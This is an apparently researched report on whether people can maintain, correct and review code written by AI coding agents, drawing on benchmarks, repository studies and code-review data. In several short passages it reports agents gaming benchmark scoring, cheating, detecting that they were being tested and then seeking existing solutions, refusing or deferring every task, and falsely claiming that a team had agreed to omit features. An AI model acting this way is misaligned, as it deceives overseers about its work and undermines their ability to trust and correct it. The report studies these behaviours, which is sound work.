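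Hidden tests may check behaviour that no agent would think to try, although Yang and colleagues found none that used a command or option missing from the program's documentation. An agent can still fail a task by overlooking a single case, which is a reasonable standard for a port but harsh for a program that only has to be useful.

In May 2026, none of the nine models tested passed every test for any program. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the programs. The agents chose to stop and submit their work in 98% of the runs, rather than running out of time, so an agent's decision to stop was almost no evidence that the program was complete.

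Scores then rose quickly. Snorkel AI (2026), which interviewed Yang that June, reports that GPT-5.5 solved a first task within a week of the launch. According to Lieret (2026), in *The first ProgramBench task was just solved by GPT 5.5 high/xhigh*, the model solved it at two reasoning settings, writing the program in C at one and in Python at the other. By October and November, the best results on public leaderboards were around 70% of tasks at the 95% threshold and around 19% solved completely. A program with 770 tests can reach the 95% threshold even if it fails 38 of them.

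Some scores don't measure the model they are listed under. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, published by DeepLearning.AI, shows that Claude Fable 5 had a "fallback rate" of 100% on *ProgramBench*, meaning that the model refused each task or passed it to the weaker Opus 4.8.

Cheating could also inflate scores. In the side experiment with internet access, the AI judges flagged Claude Sonnet 4.6 for cheating most often, on 36% of tasks, and GPT 5 mini on only 1%. The main benchmark blocks the internet for this reason, but Snorkel AI (2026) noted in July that the *ProgramBench* team had found agents gaming the scoring even without internet access. In Snorkel's own benchmark, Fable 5 showed signs of detecting that it was being tested in 49% of trials, compared with about 17% for Opus 4.8, and agents that detected the test tended to look for an existing solution. These findings don't show that cheating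 caused the rise in *ProgramBench* scores, but they do mean that somebody has to inspect how an agent got a high score before treating the program as the agent's own work.

### Building from written requirements

Most people who want software don't have a finished copy of it for the agent to imitate. *Zero2Repo* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), from a different team than *ProgramBench*, therefore gave agents a written description of the product, a list of the functions or commands it had to offer, and an empty folder. The agents chose the design themselves.

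These descriptions are far more detailed than a typical request, such as the potter's for an online shop. In one task, the agent must write a program that reads configuration files and lets users choose how it converts decimal numbers. A hidden test checks that the program can return 0.1 as exactly 0.1, although computers normally store only a close approximation.

*Zero2Repo* has 17 tasks in six programming languages, and an agent must pass every hidden test to solve a task. GPT-6 Astra, running in Codex, solved 15 of them in October 2026. This took a little over four hours of agent time and cost about $81. The same model solved 12 in OpenCode, another program for running coding agents. Each combination had one try per task, so luck may explain some of the difference. The first 11 tasks came from well-known projects that the models had very likely seen in training, so scores on unfamiliar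 software would probably be lower.

The failures are more informative for oversight than the ranking. Of 121 failed programs that went through all the tests, 95 passed at least 90% of them and 23 passed at least 99%. One program failed a single test out of 388, and an owner without the hidden tests would find it very hard to tell that program from a complete one. Another 51 attempts never got a full result, mostly because the agent ran out of time or stopped without submitting anything, but those failures would be obvious to an owner.

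Even a few failed tests can be serious. No agent solved the task of writing a navigation filter, which estimates position from imperfect sensor readings. The leading combination passed 308 of the task's 320 tests. *Zero2Repo* doesn't identify what caused each failure, so the 12 failures could be trivial or could make the filter unsafe to use.

Models from about a year earlier failed in more basic ways. *RepoGenesis* (Peng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) had agents build web microservices, which are small programs that answer requests over a network. GitHub's Copilot, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, got the best result. About 95% of its Python services started successfully, but it scored only 24% for correct behaviour. Most of the team works at Microsoft, which owns GitHub, though 24% is still a low score.

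Peng and colleagues sorted 277 failures into three groups:

| Main problem | Python | Java | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files that don't agree with one another | 63% | 29% | 50% |
| Poor overall architecture | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| Missing or incompatible outside libraries | 11% | 45% | 24% |

Two files disagree when, for example, one saves a customer's email address as `email` and the other looks for `email_address`. Each file looks fine by itself, so a reviewer reading them one at a time could easily miss the fault. Java's compiler rejects many such mismatches before the program runs, which may be why they made up a smaller share of the Java failures. The groups also overlap, since files are more likely to disagree when the architecture is poor.

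These results suggest that agents' mistakes have become less common but also harder to find. People can quickly tell that a service is broken when it fails three-quarters of its checks, but to find the fault in a program that fails one check in 388, someone has to try the right case. The comparison is rough because the two benchmarks have different tasks and *RepoGenesis* counts partial successes in ways that *Zero2Repo* doesn't.

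### How the code is organised

Yang and colleagues also compared the structure of agents' programs with that of the human-written originals. They included only attempts that passed at least 75% of the tests, which left 207 attempts at 88 programs.

The agents wrote much less code than the human-written originals contained. Their median program had 1,173 lines in three files, compared with 3,068 lines in 15 files for the originals, and 85% of their programs were shorter than the original. Their folders were also nested less deeply, with a median of one level compared with two for the originals. About two-thirds of the agents' programs were shallower than the original, and only 2% were deeper.

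The agents also divided their code into far fewer functions, the named blocks that each do one job:

| Model | Functions, agent | Functions, human | Lines per function, agent | Lines per function, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39 | 133 | 29 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44 | 182 | 35 | 24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 63 | 42 | 26 |
| GPT 5.4 | 9 | 88 | 26 | 24 |

The human figures vary because each model succeeded on different programs.

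Several things besides poor design could make the agents' code shorter. Some of these programs failed up to a quarter of their tests, so they may do less. Agents chose Python for 36% of all attempts, and Python usually needs fewer lines than C, Go or Rust, the languages of most originals. The agents also earned no credit for good structure. The median original has been developed for about eight years by about 22 contributors, so it will contain code that nobody would write on a first attempt.

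The agents' programs aren't obviously harder to oversee, since a reviewer could read 1,173 lines in much less time than 3,068. They are more likely to be hard to correct. Parnas advised confining each likely change to a small amount of code, and a program with nine functions has few separate parts in which to confine one. GPT 5.4 typically wrote nearly all of a program in one step, and in about 40% of its attempts it never went back to modify a file, so a person would have had hardly any intermediate versions to inspect.

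This comparison stops at Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.4, which scored far below the best models of late 2026, and newer models may organise code differently. To check, someone could reconstruct the programs from an archive at Stanford and repeat what Yang and colleagues did. The archive has results for 12 models and complete records of the agents' sessions.

Agents told to divide their code into modules can still organise it badly. In *AI-Generated Smells*, Zhu, Tsantalis and Rigby (2026) used static analysis to look for "code smells", patterns that don't stop a program working but often point to a bad design. They tested MetaGPT, a system of cooperating agents, by having it build games, a flashcard app, a budget tracker and an online bookshop. In early trials the agents tended to put everything in one script, much as agents did in *ProgramBench*, so Zhu and colleagues asked for separate modules. The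 agents then produced more files, but they scattered related behaviour among them and repeated code instead of sharing it, a result Zhu and colleagues call a "modular mirage".

That finding is a good reason not to treat a high file count as a sign of maintainability. Their main statistical claim is weaker. They report a "Volume-Quality Inverse Law" because programs with more lines tended to have more architectural smells (a rank correlation of 0.94, where 1 is perfect). But they counted smells per program instead of per thousand lines. A larger program has more of nearly everything, and the same would probably be true of programs that people wrote. The study had no human-written systems for comparison, and all 20 systems came from one model, Qwen-Coder 480B.

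They also conclude that more detailed prompts don't help. But their longer prompts mostly added features, such as coins and a menu in a game, without adding guidance on design. A fairer test would keep the features the same and add guidance on how to organise them.

The audit did include human code in a smaller experiment with 90 programming-contest problems. The tool flagged 11 overlong functions in Qwen-Coder 480B's solutions and one in the human solutions. The human solutions had four cases of poorly contained data, a smell that the models never produced. Static analysis also makes errors, such as the tool's warnings about heavy use of `range()`, a basic Python function for repeating a step. Benchmarks such as SlopCodeBench and CodeThread test more directly whether any of these smells makes agents' code harder to change.

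### Utilities that failed less often than the originals

The best evidence in agents' favour comes from ten small Linux programs. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026) had Claude Code write new versions with Opus 4.8, then fuzzed the new and standard versions in the same way. They counted only crashes and hangs (when a program gets stuck or takes impractically long). The standard versions had 19 distinct failures and the agents' versions had five. The agents' versions did better for five programs and equally well for the other five.

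Three of the agents' five failures came from older, human-written libraries that both versions used. Excluding failures in shared libraries, the human versions had 13 failures and the agents' versions had two. One of the 13 was in tnftp, a file-transfer program, which crashed if a user put a tab instead of a space between two parts of a command. The agents' version did not. One of the agents' two failures also occurred in the human version. The other was an inefficient method in ptx, which makes an index of the words in a text. It needed more than ten minutes for a 2.6-megabyte file with no line breaks, even though Claude had instructions to avoid unnecessarily slow methods.

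Agents are at a disadvantage in this comparison because the standard programs are widely used and some have had decades of repairs. Miller helped invent fuzzing and has used it to test Linux utilities for much of that time. The agents weren't allowed to fuzz their own programs before the final test.

But fuzzing for crashes doesn't show whether a program gives the right answers, and a program can avoid some crashes by doing less. The agents' version of tnftp avoided one crash because it silently ignores accented letters and other non-English characters typed at its prompt. Their version of dash, a program that runs typed commands, avoided another by rejecting an unusual construction that the standard version tries to process. Neither is necessarily a bad choice, but a user who needed the missing behaviour would consider its absence a fault.

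The work also involved much more supervision than the benchmarks did. Agents turned each program's manual into a list of features and a set of tests, then wrote a design, then wrote the code. Fresh agents checked the result against the manual and looked for security faults. When the manual was unclear, a person decided what the program should do, sometimes by running the original. The project therefore falls somewhere between whole-system generation and development with human checkpoints.

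The supervision mattered most for make, which programmers use to build large programs from their source files. The agents' version passed all the tests that agents had written and went through more than 20 AI audits, but it could still build little more than a simple C program. Shafique and colleagues discovered this by trying to build the Linux kernel and 17 other pieces of software with it, and needed about another week to get it working. The agents' version of less, a program for reading text files, accepted 11 options but ignored them, and four rounds of audits missed this. Agents also falsely claimed that the team had agreed to leave some features out.

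The five failures were in programs that people had already tested and sent back for repairs, so the count doesn't show how reliable the first versions were. The study also didn't include a comparison with unsupervised agents, so it can't show how much of the result was due to the people.

The study by Shafique and colleagues suggests that agents' code is not always short and poorly divided. The agents' versions of the smallest utilities were much shorter than the standard ones, but their versions of the four largest programs, at roughly 9,000 to 20,000 lines, were similar in size to the standard ones. Shafique and colleagues judged the agents' tnftp to be more modular than the original. These agents had a newer model than those in *ProgramBench*'s analysis, a separate design stage and explicit instructions about maintainability, any of which could explain the difference.

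*ProgramBench*, *Zero2Repo*, *RepoGenesis* and the code-smell audit don't have people review, debug or correct the code after agents hand it in. Shafique and colleagues come a little closer, because they traced every fuzzing failure, including those in agents' programs, to the line that caused it. People can therefore debug generated programs of this size at least some of the time. But the team had supervised the work, and it doesn't report how long the debugging took or whether the agents' code was harder to follow than the human code.

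The team also asked an agent to make one later change: replacing the library that ptx uses to match text, because the old one could run out of memory on certain patterns. The agent finished in about 15 minutes. It found that two of the program's options relied on a notation the new library didn't support, and asked a person what to do. Shafique and colleagues conclude that new staff will be able to modify such programs without knowing how the code works, if they have the original prompts, specifications and tests. One library swap in a program of about 1,600 lines is very little evidence for that, especially since the person still had to make a decision that affected users.

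## What happens when agent-written code is changed later

The library swap in ptx was a single later change, and it went well. Other researchers have studied many more later changes, some by running experiments in which agents or people extended existing code, and others by following real projects on GitHub for months. Nearly all of this evidence is about correction. In most of the experiments an agent made the later change, so we learn more about the code than about people's ability to correct it.

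### The same change to human and agent code

A fair test needs two versions of the same code, one by people and one by an agent, and the same later change to both. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, built such pairs with a method they call CodeThread. They started with 1,377 tasks from versions of SWE-bench and a similar benchmark, some of which request new features instead of bug fixes. The method has four steps:

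1. Delete the contents of a few functions in the human-written code, but keep their names and inputs.
2. Have an agent fill the gaps, using a description that a language model wrote from the original functions.
3. Check that the agent's version passes the tests the human version passed, and that it still fails the tests for the later request. This leaves the request still to do.
4. Give the request to the same model twice, once on the human version and once on the agent's version, and run the same tests on both results.

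GLM 4.7, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, attempted 397 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, whose changes are longer and span several files. It satisfied 179 of the requests (45%) on human code and 135 (34%) on its own code, a gap of 11 points. On the smaller set of tasks that all four models attempted, GLM's gap was 13.1 points, which is the headline figure.

Most of the gaps were smaller. Across all four models and all the benchmarks, the models made roughly 2,560 pairs of attempts, succeeding on about 53% with human code and 48% with agent code. The outcomes differed in 454 pairs, fewer than a fifth of the total, and in about 292 of those the model succeeded only on the human code. If it made no difference who wrote the code, we would expect about 227, and chance would almost never produce such an uneven split. The exact size of the gap is less certain, because Patel and colleagues ran each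 attempt only once and the models shared many of the tasks.

The gap also varied between models and tasks. GPT-5 did about as well on agent code as on human code in the three SWE-bench sets. On FeatBench, a set of requests for new features, it scored 12.5 points lower on agent code, but that is a difference of only two tasks, because just 16 were common to all the models. Refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) had the largest average drop, about 8 points, compared with 4 for bug fixes.

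Patel and colleagues then looked for the cause, using 405 of the pairs with different outcomes. Four standard measures of the complexity and length of the first piece of code did not predict which version would fail. Whether the agent had changed how the code handles bad input or errors was a better predictor. Such a change multiplied the odds that the model would succeed only on the human version by 1.83, which would raise a 60% chance to 73%.

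Suppose a function in a shop's software looks up a customer's delivery address. If there is no address, the human-written version reports an error, while the agent's version returns a blank address. Both versions pass the tests, because nobody wrote one for a customer without an address. Later, someone asks for a feature that emails every customer whose address is missing. A feature triggered by that error could work with the human's code, but with the agent's code it would never send the email, because no error occurs. A reviewer could easily miss the difference, because it may be a single default value.

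This explains only part of the gap. An AI judge reviewed 262 cases in which the model had failed only on agent code that behaved differently from the human original. It traced 54 failures (21%) to that difference and found no link in about three-quarters of the cases.

CodeThread may exaggerate how hard agent code is to maintain, for several reasons. People wrote the tests for the later request to suit the human code, so the tests may check for the kind of error that the human version reports. The codebases are also public, and if a model memorized the real fix during training, that fix will suit the human version better. The third step may also be unfair to agents, because it dropped tasks where the agent filled a gap so well that it also fixed the later bug. Patel and colleagues say that this filter kept a large majority of the tasks, but GLM 4.7's results cover only 704 of the 1,377.

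However, the agents wrote only three or four functions on average, in a codebase that people had designed. The gap could be much wider if agents had designed the whole system.

### Agents that extend their own programs

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on building programs from scratch and then repeatedly extending them. It has 36 problems, divided into 196 stages. The paper calls these stages "checkpoints", but no person inspects anything between them. In one problem, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files for pieces of text. The next stage adds two more programming languages. Later stages add searches based on the structure of the code, then automatic corrections, then three further languages. An agent that wrote the first version only for Python may have to rewrite much of it at the second stage.

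The agent never sees the tests or the stages still to come. Each stage starts a new session, so the agent can infer its earlier reasoning only from the previous stage's code. The benchmark specifies what the program should do but leaves its internal design to the agent, so it models whole-system generation more closely than CodeThread does.

Orlanski and colleagues measured two kinds of decay. The first, erosion, is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. To calculate it, they start with cyclomatic complexity, a count of the independent routes through a function, which goes up by one with each decision such as an "if". Each function then gets a "mass":

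mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the mass of all functions with a complexity above 10, divided by the mass of all functions. Suppose a program has one function of 100 lines with complexity 20, and five functions of 25 lines with complexity 4. The large function has a mass of 20 × √100 = 200, and each small one has a mass of 4 × √25 = 20, so the program's erosion is 200 / 300, or 0.67. Splitting the large function into functions with complexity of 10 or less would reduce erosion to zero. Because the cutoff is strict, lowering a function's complexity from 11 to 10 removes its entire mass from the numerator.

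The second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code, such as a variable the program uses only once.

Erosion increased during 77% of the attempts, and verbosity during 75.5%. In one problem, the main function that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages, and its complexity from 13 to 92. By the end it handled seven command-line options with seven nearly identical pairs of branches, where a programmer would normally write one shared function. Agents also wrote few, long functions in *ProgramBench*, but here we can see how such a function grows as the code is changed.

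For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 human-written Python projects, from hobby projects to major frameworks, at up to 30 points in each project's history. The table shows averages for these projects and for some of the agents.

| Code | Stages with every test passed | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human projects | – | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| GPT 5.2 Codex | 9.7% | 0.73 | 0.50 |
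| GPT 5.3 Codex | 11.2% | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| GPT 5.4 | 10.7% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| GPT 5.5 | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT 5.5, told to avoid "slop" | 9.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2% | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 0.76 | 0.48 |

OpenAI's models wrote tidier code with each release, while Anthropic's became slightly worse on both measures. So a newer model won't necessarily write code that decays less.

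Erosion also grew about five times as fast per step in the agents' code as in the human projects, and verbosity grew nearly seven times as fast. But these rates are hard to compare because a step means different things in the two groups. For an agent, it is a large new feature in a program that started from an empty folder. For a human project, it is the gap between two sampled points in a history that may be many years long, and by then one more feature barely changes the average. The direction of change is easier to compare. Erosion rose in 53% of the human projects, well below the agents' 77%. Human projects also tend to get more verbose, as Lehman's law of increasing complexity would suggest. Verbosity rose in 68% of them, not far below the agents' figure.

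Orlanski and colleagues also tried two sets of instructions on three OpenAI models. The first told the agent to avoid common faults such as heavy nesting and functions that do too much. The second told it to plan, write a simple solution and then refactor it. Both lowered erosion and verbosity from the start, but the code then decayed at about the same rate as it did without them. Only GPT 5.4, given the first set, finished with better code than it began with. These results count somewhat against the prediction that regular restructuring slows decay, though telling an agent to refactor doesn't guarantee that it does it well.

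The lower starting level still makes a big difference. With those instructions, GPT 5.5's code was on average less eroded than human code and about as verbose, so the finding that agents' code is twice as eroded as human code depends on what people ask for. But the instructions also reduced the share of stages that GPT 5.5 fully passed, from 14.8% to 9.2%.

No agent passed every test at every stage of any problem. The share of stages in which the program's central functions all worked fell from 65% at the start to 36% at the end, and the average cost of a stage more than doubled. The later stages may have been harder, so these results don't establish that the decaying code caused the decline. Testing that would require giving agents the same late stage to build on clean, human-written code, as CodeThread does for its shorter tasks.

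There is also direct evidence against blaming erosion, which had a correlation of only −0.02 with success at the next stage (0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one). The number of lines was a better predictor, with correlations of −0.21 with success and 0.50 with cost, so larger programs were more expensive to extend and somewhat more likely to fail.

Two other benchmarks follow code through a series of changes. SWE-CI takes its changes from the histories of public projects and uses agents' success at later steps as a sign of how well their earlier decisions hold up. Orlanski and colleagues point out that agents in SWE-CI start from codebases that people designed and may have seen the real changes in training. In EvoClaw, which chains agents' work across 98 milestones, the pass rate fell from 80% to 38%.

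In *Needle in the Repo*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead inspect the code for known structural mistakes. They wrote 21 small C++ projects, each with a request that an agent can satisfy either properly or by a shortcut. In one project, the code needs to add up several kinds of numbers. A single general function would handle all of them, but 17 of the 23 combinations of model and tool wrote a separate copy for each kind. Those copies give the right answers, but every new kind of number will need another one. Across all the projects, 64 of the 483 results (13%) passed the ordinary tests but failed the structural check. Only 4% of results passed when the request tested whether the agent would keep unnecessary dependencies out of the code.

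Those checks reflect their writers' judgement, and some are debatable. Many C++ programmers would be happy with four one-line functions, for example. *Needle in the Repo* also doesn't compare the agents with human programmers, or show that code that fails its checks is harder to change later.

### When people make the next change

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) is a randomised trial of whether people find AI-assisted code harder to extend, a question that CodeThread leaves open. Of its 151 participants, 95% were professional developers. In the first phase, some participants added a feature to a Java web application with an AI assistant and others without one. In the second phase, 75 new participants each received one of the resulting programs at random and had to add another feature without AI help.

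Borg and colleagues found no significant difference in how long the second group took or in the quality of its code. They found hints of a small benefit when the first developer used AI habitually, but these were very uncertain.

The result appears to conflict with CodeThread, but the trial was too small to settle much. Borg and colleagues had planned for at least 128 people in the second phase. With 75, they had an 80% chance of detecting a large effect, a 57% chance of detecting a medium one and a 17% chance of detecting a small one. CodeThread's average gap of 5 percentage points would count as a small effect by the same conventions, so even if people were affected as much as agents, the trial would probably have missed the effect. The times were also rough, because about half of the participants in the two phases took breaks and many of them had to estimate how long they had worked.

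A more basic difference is that developers wrote the code with AI help. The data come from late 2024 and early 2025, when most AI assistants completed lines or answered questions in a chat window. Developers chose which suggestions to accept and shaped the program themselves. In the report's terms, people inspected the code frequently, though informally. The participants who used AI had also said beforehand that they liked working that way. The trial is therefore decent evidence that AI help with close human involvement doesn't make code much harder for other people to extend, but it provides no evidence about code that nobody read.

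The second phase also left out some failures, because Borg and colleagues analysed only solutions that passed the acceptance tests. If a program was so confusing that its new owner gave up, it would not have counted against AI. Borg works for CodeScene, which sells the measure of code quality that the trial used, but that wouldn't affect the completion times.

### What happened to agents' files on GitHub

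Repository records cover real projects, where people decide for themselves what to change. In *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?*, Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) chose 508 files created by agents in 100 popular projects and 508 created by people in the same projects over the same period. All the files were at least six months old by the end of January 2026. The researchers then examined the 3,238 later commits that changed these files.

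In the first month, agents' files received about half as many commits as human files. The gap narrowed from the fourth month, and over the whole period agents' files received 3.0 commits per file, compared with 3.3 for human files. Adding features was the most common reason to change an agent's file, at 22% of commits compared with 15% for human files. Bug fixes made up 12% of commits to agents' files and 17% of commits to human files.

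The agents' files received fewer repairs, which could mean that they were more reliable or that developers neglected them. The records can't distinguish between the two because they show how much maintenance the files received, not how much they needed. Sawada and colleagues suggest that developers may avoid files they find hard to understand, or that some of the files may hardly be used. Developers may also give agents the less important files to write.

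The most quoted result is that people made 83% of the later commits to agents' files, but they also made 93% of the commits to human files. This suggests that people do most of the upkeep on both, though agents were more active on files that agents had created. The 83% is probably too high, because Sawada and colleagues recognised an agent by the name on the commit, and an agent running on a developer's own computer often commits under the developer's name. Khosravani and Mockus missed most of Claude Code's commits when they searched by account alone. Some of the "human" files may be agents' work for the same reason. Robbes (2026), in *Agentic Much?*, estimated from only the traces that agents leave that between 22% and 29% of 128,018 GitHub projects had already adopted coding agents.

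The records show developers changing agent-written files in large numbers, mostly to extend them. They don't show how long those changes took, how many caused regressions, or whether the developers understood the files themselves or had an agent explain them.

### What happened to projects that adopted agents

Other researchers have compared whole projects before and after they began using AI tools. Most active projects grow more complex with or without AI tools, so the usual method is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in projects that adopted the tool with the change in similar projects that didn't.

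Suppose a project's complexity score rises from 1,000 to 1,500 in the months after it adopts an AI tool, while the score of a similar project without the tool rises from 1,000 to 1,100. The second project shows what would probably have happened to the first without the tool, so the tool's estimated effect is an increase from 1,100 to 1,500, or about 36%. This estimate is valid only if the two scores would have risen equally without the tool. Researchers can't observe that directly, but they can check whether the scores were already diverging before the first project adopted it.

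*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) used this method on 806 projects that adopted the code editor Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025. It dated each adoption by the first commit of a Cursor settings file, and compared these projects with 1,380 others that used the same programming languages and had similar ages, activity and recent growth. The two groups' trends did not differ significantly before adoption.

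In the first month, the projects that adopted Cursor added three to five times as many lines of code as expected, but the gain was gone after two months. Static analysis warnings rose by 30% and code complexity by 42%, and both increases lasted.

Those last two figures are totals for the whole codebase, so they tend to rise as a project grows. He and colleagues ran a second analysis that accounted more fully for this growth and found that size explained most of both increases. After this adjustment, Cursor had no clear effect on warnings, and the extra complexity fell to about 9%. A project that grew equally fast without Cursor would therefore have collected about as many warnings.

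He and colleagues found that complexity slows later work, but not enough to have used up the gain in speed. They estimate that complexity would have to increase roughly threefold to cancel the benefit of Cursor, far more than it did. They think many developers tried the tool with enthusiasm, got frustrated and used it less, but a settings file in the codebase can't show whether anyone still used Cursor six months later.

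In *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026) repeated the analysis for coding agents that open their own pull requests, mostly in projects that adopted them in spring and summer 2025. In 401 projects where an agent was the first visible AI tool, commits rose by 36% and added lines by 77% on average, and the gains were still there after six months. In 117 projects that already used an AI editor, output rose briefly and then fell below the expected level. Complexity rose by 35% in the first group and 43% in the second. Warnings rose by 18% in the first group and 19% in the second, although the 19% rise could be due to chance.

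The results for projects with AI editors are less reliable. Agarwal and colleagues could match those 117 projects to only 73 others. Code complexity in the 117 projects was also already higher than expected two months before the first pull request from an agent, so something else may have been driving it up. For example, a team might start a large new feature and then bring in an agent to help with it. The feature would have made the code more complex anyway, but the difference-in-differences estimate would include all of the increase in the agent's effect.

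An overlapping team went back to the same projects to see whether the way people had set up their agents mattered. Some projects keep a file of instructions for agents in the codebase, such as which conventions to follow. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found that in projects where agents were the first AI tool, complexity rose by 53% without such files and by 27% with them, and the gap widened over time. In SlopCodeBench, by contrast, instructions didn't slow the code's decay.

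The files may not explain the difference between 53% and 27%. Projects that had them were also more popular and more active, and their maintainers may have reviewed agents' work more strictly. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues looked for the files at the end of the period, so some projects may have added them only after adopting agents. A rough calculation from the published margins of error also suggests that chance alone would produce a gap this large nearly one time in five. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues treat the result as an idea to test.

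### How far the experiments and records agree

The experiments can show what caused a difference, because the same model makes the same change to two versions of the code. But their tasks are short, and agents usually make the later changes. The records cover months of real work by people and agents together, but project owners decide whether to adopt an agent and what to use it for, so any difference could have a cause other than the agent.

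Both kinds of evidence show that complexity increases as agents work on a codebase. Researchers who study repositories use complexity and warnings as signs that code will be hard to change later. But when Patel et al. and Orlanski et al. checked such measures against actual changes, the measures poorly predicted whether the changes succeeded. A 42% increase in complexity is therefore weak evidence that a project has become much harder to correct.

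Size seems to be a better warning sign. In SlopCodeBench, longer programs cost more to extend, and in the Cursor projects, code growth accounted for most of the extra warnings and complexity. This suggests that the main risk in these projects was the amount of code the tools added, more than its quality. That would make human oversight harder, because people still have to understand whatever the agents add. Complexity may matter more to people than these experiments suggest. The measure used in the repository studies was designed to reflect how hard code is for a person to follow, but the checks of its predictive value used agents.

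Most of these results also rest on models and tools from 2025 or earlier:

| Source | Who made the later changes | Age of the models or tools |
|---|---|---|
| Borg and colleagues | People without AI | AI assistants of late 2024 |
| He and colleagues | People using Cursor | January 2024 to August 2025 |
| Sawada and colleagues | Mostly people, by name | Files from before August 2025, changes up to January 2026 |
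| Agarwal and colleagues, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues | People and agents | Up to November 2025 |
| Patel and colleagues | Agents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, from 2025, with GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5 |
| Orlanski and colleagues | Agents | Up to GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, from spring 2026 |

These models' success rates probably understate what the models of late 2026 can do, since GPT-6 Astra was already solving most of the *Zero2Repo* tasks in October. It is harder to predict how the gap between human and agent code will change. A stronger model may write code that is easier to extend, but it may also cope better with poor code, which would make poor code harder to detect in any test where agents make the next change.

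The most important case for oversight is a person changing code that an agent wrote without supervision. Patel and colleagues considered adding this case to CodeThread but decided against it because they would have had to recruit many developers.

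## How much people can review and understand

Coding agents write far more code than they did two years ago, but people read code no faster. Old studies of human reviewers are therefore still good evidence, even though studies of models go out of date quickly. Most of the older studies measure code review. Newer experiments test how well people understand code that an AI helped write, but nearly all use very small programs.

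### Reading speed and faults found

*The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) analysed two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246, from the Personal Software Process, a training method in which developers review their own work and log every fault. Reading speed affected the share of faults they found, even after the analysis allowed for differences in ability. At 200 lines an hour or less, developers found more than half of the faults in their code and nearly two-thirds of those in their designs. *Quality Is Free, Personal Reviews Improve Software Quality at No Cost* (2016) used later data from the same kind of course and put the share for designs at 53%.

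These developers were checking short programs that they had written themselves, and the totals include only faults that somebody eventually found. Someone reading part of a large system they hadn't written would probably do worse.

The best-known company figures on code review come from Cisco, where Smart Bear, a firm that sells a code review tool, analysed about 2,500 reviews. According to AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, reviewers should read about 200 lines at a time, 400 at most, at a rate below 500 lines an hour. Conley, a blogger who went through the results, notes that when reviewers read more than 450 lines an hour, they found fewer faults per line than average in 87% of cases.

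Nobody knew how many faults Cisco's code really contained, so Smart Bear had to count those found per thousand lines. That makes the limit on size hard to interpret. If a reviewer finds five faults in an hour and then loses concentration, the result is 25 faults per thousand lines for a 200-line change but only five for a 1,000-line change. The real limit may then be about an hour of attention, whatever the size of the change. Conley was also bothered that reviewers seemed to find faults at a steady rate, when the rate ought to depend on the code and the reviewer's experience. I would treat 200 lines an hour as a sensible working figure, not a fixed limit.

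### What reviewers catch

Reviewers do more than find faults. Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, studied reviews at Microsoft. Developers and managers there said the main reason for reviewing was to find defects, but only 14% of the 570 review comments in the study were about defects, while 29% suggested improvements to code that already worked. The comments about defects mostly concerned small, local mistakes. Reviewers said the hardest part was understanding the change.

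The 14% is a share of comments, so it doesn't mean that reviewers missed 86% of the bugs. Comments that make code clearer also help whoever has to correct it later. But the study gives reason not to assume that a colleague who read and approved a change searched it thoroughly for deep faults.

Reviews like these work partly because the changes are small. *Modern Code Review: A Case Study at Google* (Sadowski et al., 2018) found that the median change at Google modified 24 lines and about 90% of changes touched fewer than ten files. At 200 lines an hour, 24 lines take about seven minutes to review. A pull request of 670 lines, the average for OpenAI's agent-built application, would take more than three hours.

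### Reading a million lines

At 200 lines an hour, one person would need 5,000 hours to review a million lines, or 125 forty-hour weeks. Even at Smart Bear's upper limit of 500 lines an hour, it would take 50 weeks. But Google's developers spent an average of only 3.2 hours a week on reviews. With that much time each, 100 of them reviewing 200 lines an hour would need almost 16 weeks.

The calculation overstates the time needed, because a million lines usually include tests, comments and documentation that people can read faster or skip. But if reviewers found about the same share of the faults as Kemerer and Paulk's developers did, nearly half could remain after all 5,000 hours. The code would also have changed in the meantime, as Bun's did when it had several new releases within six months of its port.

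Dividing a review among more people makes it faster, but it doesn't help them catch every kind of fault. Twenty-five people could read a million lines in five weeks, at 40,000 lines each. But someone who reads only one of two inconsistent files can easily miss the problem. Inconsistency between files was the main problem in half of the failures that Peng and colleagues classified.

An owner could instead read selectively. Reading just the 50,000 lines that handle payments, logins and data deletion, for example, would take 250 hours, or just over six weeks. This is a good use of time if the most harmful faults are in those lines. Selective reading works best when the code's structure confines risky operations to known places, as Rust's `unsafe` marking does for some memory errors, and works badly when agents have scattered related behaviour across many files. Somebody also has to know what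 is risky, and the potter with the online shop would not think to check whether two customers could buy the same vase.

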